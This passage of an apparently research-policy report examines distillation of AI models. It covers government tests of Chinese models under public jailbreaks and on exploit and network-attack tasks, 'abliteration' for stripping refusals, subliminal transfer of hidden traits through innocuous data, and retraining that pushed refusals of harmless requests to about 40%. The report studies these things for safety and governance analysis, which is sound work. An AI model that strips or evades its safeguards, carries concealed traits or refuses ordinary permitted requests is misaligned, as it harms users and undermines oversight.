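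A backdoor is artificial, but real policies also contain many conditional rules. A provider may let its assistant explain how a virus spreads but forbid it to explain how to make the virus spread faster. A distiller who collects a million answers about programming and a few hundred about biology may get no example of the prohibition, whereas every answer shows the assistant's tone. This would explain why Gudibande and colleagues found style so easy to copy, and why *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about demographic differences but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

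### Government tests of Chinese models

Anthropic's claim is about models distilled covertly from American assistants. Government evaluations come closest to testing it directly. American agencies have accused Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek of such distillation, and CAISI has tested models from all three, in one case with the UK's AI Security Institute.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, such as help with sabotage or with evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then had the model work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

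UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. An earlier evaluation of DeepSeek by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that one version of R1 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

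These results fit a student model trained mostly on coding and tool use, which might recognise an openly malicious request but miss the danger in a long technical task. They equally fit a developer that wrote its own safety data and concentrated on obvious cases. Separating the two explanations would require a version of GLM-5.2 trained without any American model's answers, which no outsider has. The comparison with R1 suggests that the developer's own choices matter a good deal, because the agencies accuse both companies of distillation, yet GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks fairly well and R1 hardly at all. CAISI's methods may have changed between the two evaluations, so the comparison is only rough.

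Part of the gap in safeguards between Chinese and American models comes from software outside the model. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the safeguards trained into the model. Anthropic is right that separate classifiers do not pass to a distilled model, but a model that Z.ai had built by itself and released for download would also come without them.

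Blocking certain answers may also limit what a student model can do, without teaching it to refuse anything. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. One possible reason is that the American companies' filters keep advanced exploits out of the answers that distillers collect. The evaluators had those filters switched off to measure the American models' abilities, but distillers can't do that. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and Moonshot may instead have had less computing power or less suitable training data.

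Political censorship is the clearest case of a rule that came from the developer. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American assistant's usage policy would not produce that pattern. A developer may even use a teacher model to write examples of a rule that the teacher's provider never adopted. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive replies on political subjects, probably for this purpose.

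### Subliminal learning

In all of these cases, a student learned a behaviour from examples in its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an exception they called subliminal learning, in which a teacher can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to it.

In the experiment, researchers instruct a model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the fine-tuned copy its favourite animal, it often says "owl". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model. Later work found it in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

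Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Call those parameters θ₀. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. On any given input, the move changes the teacher's output by roughly Jd, where J records how strongly each part of the output responds to each parameter. Now let the student take one small training step to bring its own output on that input closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference, the student's parameters move by

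s = η Jᵀ(Jd)

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the student's movement by the teacher's shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, and it usually moves the student a little closer. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. As the student learns to produce the teacher's numbers, it tends to pick up some of the change that made the teacher like owls. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, it has a different J, so the expression is no longer a square and the argument doesn't apply.

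Even for identical starting points, the argument covers only a single small training step and assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's complete output. Students in the number experiments take many steps and are trained only on the numbers. The argument also establishes the direction of the effect but not whether it will be large enough to notice.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The "rank" sets how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this result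 by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank, after which transfer became steadily stronger as the rank fell. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully trained one 3% of the time. Full training could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data.

Nief and colleagues also found that a transferred trait can depend on the instruction used in training, which limits the effect in practice. They trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a standing instruction that the student was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 97.9% of its replies to questions about the preference mentioned wolves. With no instruction, 13% did, not far above the 8.9% measured before training. A trait that depends on a particular sentence at the start of the conversation could easily disappear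 when a developer puts the student into a product.

Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that it can happen but is usually much weaker. They used Pythia, a family of small research models, and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had been trained on their text in a different order, 19% of the students did, with a typical gain of less than one point. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the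 student's general language ability.

A company that distils Claude cannot start from Claude's base model, because Anthropic has never released it. The number experiments therefore give little reason to think that Claude's values pass invisibly into models trained on its outputs without permission. The effect is a more realistic concern when a provider distils its own model into a copy of the same base, or when a developer does this with an open-weight model.

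### A teacher's priorities in its science answers

Ordinary written answers seem to pass on more of a teacher model's behavior than lists of numbers do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested almost exactly the situation that Anthropic worries about, in which a developer collects correct technical answers and no refusals. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to risk harm to people to reach a goal and the other less willing. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They used the answers to train students with different base models.

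The student models were tested on ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between achieving its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Granite, an IBM model, avoided the harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the reckless one. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The training answers contained no harmful requests and no safety advice for the students to copy.

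Much of the effect came from about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the effect, so a model trained on paraphrases of Claude's answers might still pick up some of Claude's priorities.

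The effect was less reliable with a second teacher, from the French company Mistral, whose two versions produced hardly any difference between the Granite students. Tang and Yen had also trained their teachers to differ sharply, whereas two commercial assistants may be more alike. On two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students showed no consistent difference, though their teachers had also refused at about the same rate. A student can evidently acquire a teacher's way of weighing risks from answers about chemistry, but the experiment could not have shown whether it also acquires the teacher's refusals.

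A cautious assistant may make models trained on its outputs without permission slightly more cautious, which could reassure the provider somewhat. But the provider could not rely on this effect. It cannot choose which of its assistant's dispositions a model will pick up, and the model would pick up a bad one just as easily as a good one.

### Later training and later policies

Further training can change whatever a student model inherits, so a developer can take the student's mathematical ability from one company's model and its refusals from another's. Training on 50,000 examples from China Unicom raised the refusal rate of R1's students above that of the Qwen and Llama chat versions. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training one of R1's students on data from Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning.

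Training a student model to restore its refusals can also make it refuse too many harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods of doing this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. Someone who tested only the retrained model might wrongly infer that its teacher was extremely strict.

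Some traces of a teacher model's behavior can persist through later training. Tang and Yen trained their student models further, rewarding safer choices, and all of them became more cautious, but the student of the reckless teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the unmodified teacher. People who want to remove refusals from a downloadable model can do so more directly, however. CAISI notes that methods such as "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings to suppress refusals, work on open-weight models regardless of how well those models resist jailbreaks.

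When a provider changes its policy, a student already trained on its outputs does not change. Suppose that in March a provider trains its assistant to refuse all requests for exploits, and in April a developer trains a student on the assistant's outputs, which happen to include many of those refusals. In June the provider updates its model and account system to help security researchers whose identity it has checked. The student still refuses everyone. Its developer could retrain it, but without access to the provider's list of verified researchers, the student could not apply the new rule as the provider does.

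The reverse case is worse for the provider. If it discovers in June that its assistant has been giving dangerous answers, it can block them on its own service within hours. A model trained on those answers in April will keep giving them until its developer acts, and if the developer has released the weights, copies on other people's computers will keep giving them even after that. Similarly, after Grok refused a request in OpenAI's name, OpenAI could have rewritten its use case policy the next morning, and Grok would have gone on citing it.

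## Documents that record where training data came from

Whether a student model keeps its teacher's refusals depends largely on which answers its developer collected and which of those it deleted. Outsiders usually have to guess at both, which is one reason nobody can tell how much of GLM-5.2's caution came from an American assistant. With a written record of the training data, outsiders could answer such questions. A provider could also use the record to prove a breach, instead of having to find proof in the developer's internal files.

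### What a useful record would contain

For each batch of machine-written text, a developer would need to record which model and version wrote it, the date, the terms that applied, how the developer obtained it, and what the developer removed before training.

A provider that wants to stop others from training on its model's outputs needs a record of the model's version and the terms that applied to it. An entry that lists only "Llama" would not be enough, because Meta banned training other models on Llama 3's outputs but allows it for Llama 3.1.

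The date the outputs were generated and the way they were filtered matter more to someone who wants to predict the student model's behaviour, since a provider may update its assistant at any time and a curator may have deleted the refusals. The record should also cover the teacher's own training data, since subliminal learning can pass a trait to the student through text that shows no sign of it.

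Suppose a developer releases a homework assistant in 2026 and tries to complete such a record honestly. The developer trained the model on a copy of ShareGPT, solutions it generated with DeepSeek-R1, and web pages.

| | Shared ChatGPT conversations | Solutions written by R1 | Pages from its own web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the text | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4; unknown for any one chat | R1 | Mostly people; unknown for chatbot text |
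| Version and date | Unknown | January 2025 release, run in May 2026 | Unknown for chatbot text |
| Terms | Uploader's CC0 label; unknown which OpenAI terms each user had accepted | MIT licence | Each site's terms; unknown for chatbot text |
| Route | Users, ShareGPT, an anonymous scraper, Hugging Face | Developer's own servers | Developer's crawler; earlier steps unknown |
| Filtering | Developer deleted refusals; earlier deletions unknown | Developer deleted wrong answers | Developer deleted duplicates and spam |
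| What the teacher learned from | Unknown | Partly unknown; its base model had absorbed some OpenAI answers | Unknown |

The developer left blanks in the first column because the source data lacks the information. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* lists an identification number for each conversation, the text, and a label showing whether the user or ChatGPT wrote it. The uploader mentions GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but does not mark which model wrote which answer, and gives no dates. Newer collections record more but are still incomplete. *sharetrawl* includes the model's name "where the platform discloses it", and gives the place where the link was found for about 63% of the conversations scored for harm. About 4% of the whole collection has no date.

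The developer can complete nearly every field for the R1 solutions because it generated them itself. It could do the same if it had queried Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms, so the batches a developer can document best include those it may have most reason to hide.

### Cards, tags and bills of materials

Many open-weight models come with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model, and datasets often have a similar dataset card. Both are mostly free text, so a developer can name the model whose outputs were used for training or leave it out. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an older study that found cards for only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, and little consistency in what the cards included.

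An entry can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their origins, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and had licence error rates above 50%. A licence is easier to check than a teacher model because the dataset's creator has usually published the licence somewhere.

Hugging Face also lets developers tag a model with its parent. The tag distinguishes fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and compressed copies, all of which reuse the parent's weights, but it has no category for distillation. DeepSeek made its small distilled R1 models from Qwen and Llama weights, so a family tree built from parent tags would put them under Alibaba's and Meta's models and omit R1, which generated their training examples. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped such trees for 1.86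 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They found that model cards tended to get shorter from parent to descendant, so what the first developer recorded about its data can disappear within a few generations.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components in a machine-readable format. If researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its lists to see which of its products use that library. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have been extended to AI. In SPDX 3.0, a developer can state that one model generates a dataset and that another model was trained on it. Together, these two statements describe distillation. CycloneDX has fields for a model card, the training datasets and a component's ancestors.

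If these files were complete, a hospital could automatically reject any model trained on the outputs of a teacher model it had not approved. But a file is valid under these formats even if the developer does not disclose the teacher.

### The EU's questions about synthetic data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of each general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Act defines the provider as whoever puts the model on the market, so the duty covers the developer of a student model. Open-source developers have to comply too. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide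 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers must use a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission had distillation in mind when it wrote the form. It hopes the summaries will help companies understand "how their data and models have been used".

Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data. Developers tick a box to show whether they trained on "synthetic AI-generated data created by the provider or on their behalf". If so, they must specify the "model(s) used to generate the synthetic data if available on the market" and link to those models' own summaries where these exist. In the last field, developers describe "other AI models, including provider's own AI model(s)" that are not on the market and, in some cases, the data those models were trained on.

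These questions cover AI feedback as well as copied answers, so a developer that has Claude grade its student model's answers during training must name Claude. The developer does not have to name Claude for cleaning up or labeling existing text. Much machine-written text belongs in other sections of the form, where the Commission requires less detail or different details.

| How the developer got the text | Section | What it must publish |
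|---|---|---|
| Queried the teacher, or had someone do so | 2.5 | The teacher's name, if it is on the market |
| Downloaded a public collection | 2.1 | The collection's name, if it is "large"; otherwise a general description |
| Obtained an existing private collection without a licence from rightsholders | 2.2.2 | The collection's name, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Crawled it from the web | 2.3 | The kinds of site and the main domain names |
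| Fine-tuned the teacher's own weights | 1.2 | The teacher's name, as a "model dependency" |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion. The ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna-7B came to about 370 million tokens, roughly 1/800 of that threshold, so the developer could train on all of them and disclose only that its public datasets included some synthetic text. A company that changes somebody else's model extensively enough to become the provider of a new model reports only the data it used for the modification, so if it fine-tuned on ShareGPT alone, it would have to name the collection.

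The gap in disclosure is wider for private collections. A developer that commissions a contractor to collect Claude's answers must name Claude in section 2.5 of its summary. If it instead gets the answers from a data broker that already has them, it can plausibly report them in section 2.2.2 as private machine-generated text, without mentioning Claude. Whoever collected the answers may have broken Anthropic's terms in either case.

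Even a complete entry in section 2.5 is short. To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires only names for models on the market. Developers need not give the exact mix of sources, the teacher's terms, the dates of the queries, the number of answers or the share of refusals they deleted. A developer that used 500 of Claude's answers and one that used 50 million could submit identical entries. A provider could use an entry to decide whom to investigate, but a safety tester would learn little from it about how the student behaves.

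### California's yes-or-no question

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post documentation of the training data for any generative AI system released to Californians since the start of 2022. This documentation covers twelve categories of information, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The requirement also applies to substantial modifications, which can include fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

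The twelfth item is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". The developer may add what the synthetic data was for, but does not have to name the model that generated it. The first item, "the sources or owners of the datasets", may not reveal the model either, because a developer that has stored a million of Claude's answers could reasonably list itself as the dataset's owner, particularly since providers generally let users own the output.

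OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers synthetic data in one sentence: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) gives more detail, acknowledging datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data", but it does not name the teacher model, which could be one of Inflection's own. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* attributes the writing-tool company's synthetic data to "both internal and third-party models" without naming any.

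### What developers have published in Europe

Large developers mostly waited to publish summaries of their training data until the EU could fine them. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had found only very brief descriptions of training data in OpenAI's and Google's model cards. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty to publish existed but the Commission could not enforce it. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before that year ended.

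The number of summaries then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by early August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by December (*GPAI Training Transparency*), when it considered another 46 models to be missing one. Some of the increase comes from new models and a longer search, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines worked better than the duty to publish alone.

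NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron models is one of the few that fully answer the main question in section 2.5. It lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 and five versions of Qwen as sources of synthetic data. NVIDIA risked little by disclosing this, because all six are open-weight models and DeepSeek expressly allows developers to distil R1.

Three other developers answered with almost the same sentence. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) each report that the company generated synthetic data with "its own general-purpose AI models, including" one or more examples. xAI names "Grok" without a version, MiniMax names M2.7, and OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The companies or their lawyers appear to have borrowed the wording from one another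 or from a common draft.

OpenAI says it also used "third-party models" but does not name them. The Commission's form required the names of any that were on the market.

The xAI and MiniMax summaries are harder to interpret because of the accusations against both companies. Musk testified in April that xAI used OpenAI to train its models, yet xAI named no OpenAI model in its July summary. Both statements can be true, because news reports of the testimony did not establish which models were involved or when. In February, Anthropic made an accusation about 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude, but MiniMax names only its own models as sources for M3. MiniMax could have trained an earlier model on Claude's answers, then used that model to generate examples for M3. A linked summary for M2.7 might have helped readers check this, but MiniMax did not include one.

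Anthropic is no more open about which models' outputs it trains on. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "synthetic text" among the types of content used for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* mentions "synthetic data generated by other models". AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* notes that the company did not list the models that generated its synthetic data. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic used earlier versions of Claude, but readers of its summary have to assume this.

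In its April model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs used in later training "manually or automatically", but does not name any model used to produce them. In its earlier *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

The American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. Only two of them, DeepSeek and MiniMax, appear in the Lab's December lists. The other four, Moonshot, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, are not even on the list of missing summaries. The Lab describes that list as preliminary, so the Lab may not have assessed their models yet.

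Developers fill in the "Model dependencies" field more readily than any other. The August update of SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 as the model from which the company, formerly called xAI, fine-tuned Grok 4.6. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, likewise described its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral's. Such a connection is difficult to hide between open models, because anyone can compare their weights, and developers have little reason to hide a permitted one.

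### What the auditors can grade

Blankvoort and colleagues assess each summary against up to 242 criteria, such as whether a field is complete and whether a reader could understand it. They weight important fields more heavily and average the results into grades for transparency and usefulness. In December the best transparency grades went to small or publicly supported projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, and to the German company Aleph Alpha. None of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI did better than C+.

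The Lab's auditors can measure how well a developer completed the form, but not whether its answers are true. Hugging Face put the names of the models that generated synthetic data for its SmolLM3 in the wrong field, and scored 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness on the section for synthetic and other data. MiniMax, which named only its own models, scored 92.73% for transparency and 100% for usefulness on the same section, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3*. Hugging Face did make a mistake, but the scores don't measure how candid either developer was.

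The AI Office has more authority than outside researchers, but the Commission gave it a similarly limited task. It can check whether a developer completed the form correctly and order corrections, but it does not check whether particular works went into the training data. To discover that a developer had left Claude off the form, it would need the developer's files, a witness, or tests of the model's behaviour.

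According to the Lab, Euractiv has reported that the Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement. Wilson Sonsini thinks it is hard to predict how the Office will use its powers.

### Why an honest entry is costly

A developer that trained on Claude's outputs without Anthropic's permission publicly admits it by naming Claude in section 2.5. Anthropic could use the admission as evidence of a breach and close the developer's accounts the same day. For a Chinese company, the entry might also support American sanctions if Congress passes the bill on model theft.

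The developer can omit Claude and risk a fine if the AI Office finds out. It can also write "third-party models", which is vague but not false. Or it can avoid learning where its training data came from, for example by buying data from a broker without asking how the broker got it. Penalties for false entries do little to prevent this, since several fields require only information that is publicly known or known to the developer.

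Conventus Law notes that AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets and recommends that developers prepare their disclosure under legal privilege, which generally keeps communications with lawyers out of an opponent's hands. This is sensible advice for any company facing a lawsuit, but it also means that providers may never see the most candid version of the record.

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that developers state when a field does not apply, because a reader cannot otherwise tell "none" from "not disclosed". The Commission similarly requires developers of models released before August 2025 to identify any information they cannot recover and explain why it is missing. Extending that requirement to newer models would help the developer of the homework assistant, who cannot know which version of ChatGPT wrote each shared chat. But a less honest developer could leave the field blank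 by falsely claiming that the information cannot be recovered.

Developers would have less to lose by being honest about their training data if they could disclose it confidentially. The AI Act already requires them to keep technical documentation that includes the provenance of their training data and to give it to the AI Office on request. Officials could compare this documentation with the public summary without revealing the details to Anthropic or a competitor. However, free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the requirement would not cover many small distilled models.

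A legislature could create a safe harbour that bars a provider from using a developer's own disclosure as evidence against it. More developers would probably then name the models whose outputs they trained on. Providers would have good reason to object, because a developer that had broken their terms could stop them from using the best evidence of the breach by publishing it. The law could let providers sue on other evidence, such as their own logs, but a developer that feared those logs would still hesitate to publish an entry that confirmed them.

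Under either arrangement, somebody would still have to act on the record. If the AI Office found Claude's answers listed in a confidential file, it could fine the developer for leaving Claude out of the public summary. The fine would not enforce Anthropic's terms of use, and Article 53 would not require the student model to follow Anthropic's usage policy. A customer that saw the teacher's name in an accurate summary could decide not to buy the model, or could test its refusals before buying it.

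## Tracing a behaviour back to its source by testing the model

When a developer doesn't publicly disclose its teacher model, a provider or regulator can still test the student model for traces of the teacher. This is called behavioural attribution, which means inferring a model's teacher or training data from what the model writes. Some tests need almost no resources, while others require an earlier version of the suspect model or enough computing power to train several models for comparison.

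Any test can miss a teacher model that the developer used or point to one that the developer never used. The second error, a false positive, matters more when the result may lead to an accusation.

### Asking the model who made it

Asking a chatbot who developed it gives only weak evidence of its source, because a language model produces whatever name its training made most probable after such a question. Developers usually train a model to give their own company's name, but if they do too little of this training, the model can instead give a name that appears often in the rest of its data. Grok made a similar mistake when it refused a request in OpenAI's name.

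Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven (26%) misstated their identity. They also collected user reports of such errors. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted its API to an OpenAI page. iFlytek blamed overlapping training datasets. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese what it was.

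Later studies had similar results. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to disrupt how a model describes itself, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These figures measure how often models give a wrong name. To measure how often a wrong name reveals distillation, researchers would need to know which of the models had been trained on the named company's outputs. Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination because the confused models' answers differed greatly from those of the models they named. The difference is good evidence that iFlytek was not reselling ChatGPT under another name. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on 50,000 of ChatGPT's answers and much other text could differ from ChatGPT in most respects and still have learned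 to give its name.

When a model names itself correctly, that is also no evidence that it wasn't distilled from another model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. If those companies can train a model to name itself reliably, so can a distiller, so the test mostly catches developers who were careless about their data.

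### What a name is worth

A model that names a provider's assistant when asked who it is gives only weak evidence that it was distilled from that assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider examines 1,000 models, 200 of which developers deliberately distilled from its assistant. Of those 200, 60% name the assistant when asked who they are. So do 30% of the other 800, because their developers trained them on web pages that contained the assistant's answers. In total, 360 models name the assistant, and only 120 of them, or a third, were deliberately distilled from it.

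That gives 120 distilled models and 240 others that name the assistant. If a model names it, the probability that its developer distilled it is 120 out of 360, or one third. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any such figures:

odds after the test = odds before × (rate among distilled models / rate among the others)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 4, and the two rates are 60% and 30%. Hearing the name changes the odds to 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If the model gives another name, the probability falls only to 12.5%.

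A positive result is weak evidence mainly because of false positives. Even if every distilled model named the assistant, the probability that a model was distilled, given a positive result, would be only 45%. If instead only 3% of the other models named it, that probability would rise to 83%. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a model that learned the name from web text will tend to give it again. A second test helps more if its errors have different causes.

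### Grammar as a fingerprint

A developer can easily delete a teacher model's name from the training data, but the teacher's habits of phrasing are harder to remove. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained students from GPT-2, a small model, each on the answers of one of five larger open-weight models, then tried to identify each student's teacher. Comparing the wording of students and teachers worked hardly better than guessing.

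Grammar worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog slept" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a classifier on the 50 most common four-word patterns. It chose the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifier had to choose one of the five teachers, so if the true teacher had not been on the list, every answer would have been a false positive.

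*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for identifying a model's teacher that needs only text and allows for an inconclusive result. The tester sends the same prompts, 200 in most of the experiments, to the suspect model and to each possible teacher. SCOUT counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, drops those that all the candidates use at similar rates, and averages the rest into a profile of each candidate. It then measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile.

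A candidate with a very ordinary style will be close to everybody, so SCOUT corrects for this:

Z = (suspect's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / spread of those other distances

The candidate with the lowest Z is the likeliest teacher. If its lead over the runner-up is too small, SCOUT gives no verdict.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on twelve public models that other developers had made by training those two further. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher from ten candidates in all fourteen cases, with both mathematical and conversational prompts. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two base models DeepSeek had started from. The teacher's grammar evidently survived a good deal of later training, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers without showing it more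 of the teacher's text.

The researchers also trained 19 small students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether SCOUT would name another model instead. It never did, but 19 students per group is a small sample. A test with a true false-positive rate of 15% would also produce no false positives in 19 trials about one time in twenty. If SCOUT finds 95% of teachers and a provider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model was the teacher, a positive result raises that chance to 61% with a false-positive rate of 15%, or to 96% with a rate of 1%. The experiment is too small to show which rate is closer to the true one.

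SCOUT was also much less accurate when the list included models closely related to the true teacher. A provider might therefore be able to show that a student learned from Claude but not from which version, and so might not know which terms applied.

### Why Kimi K3 reads like Claude

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used leading assistants as the classifiers. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five assistants to name the model behind each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The best assistant, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies.

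The three strongest classifiers (Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) made some of the same mistakes. Each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, MiniMax M3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT models. Desai and colleagues note that this fits the reported distillation campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot ran a campaign against Claude between May and July 2026; Kimi K3 came out in July. It says Z.ai ran a 17-day campaign in June and July; GLM-5.3 came out in August.

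The classifiers might instead attribute text to a famous company whenever they can't identify the model that wrote it. Fable 5.2's training data end in June 2026, before Kimi K3 existed. Its attributions to Anthropic were correct only 51% of the time, and its attributions to OpenAI 39%. Some of the errors may have occurred because the model that wrote the text was trained on the named company's outputs, but nobody knows how many.

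Two results count against this explanation for Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 had attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to Moonshot, so it could recognise Moonshot's earlier style. It also attributed every text by GPT-6.1 Sol to OpenAI, although that model came out in late September. Desai and colleagues then compared the texts using the frequencies of 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length, a method that doesn't depend on what an assistant learned in training. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were again closest to a Claude model.

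Another possibility is that new models from many companies have converged on a dense style. When the researchers adjusted for measures of that style, Kimi K3's shift towards Claude shrank by about half and GLM-5.3's by about 30%, but both models stayed closest to Claude. So Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude is probably real, and distillation is a good explanation for at least part of it.

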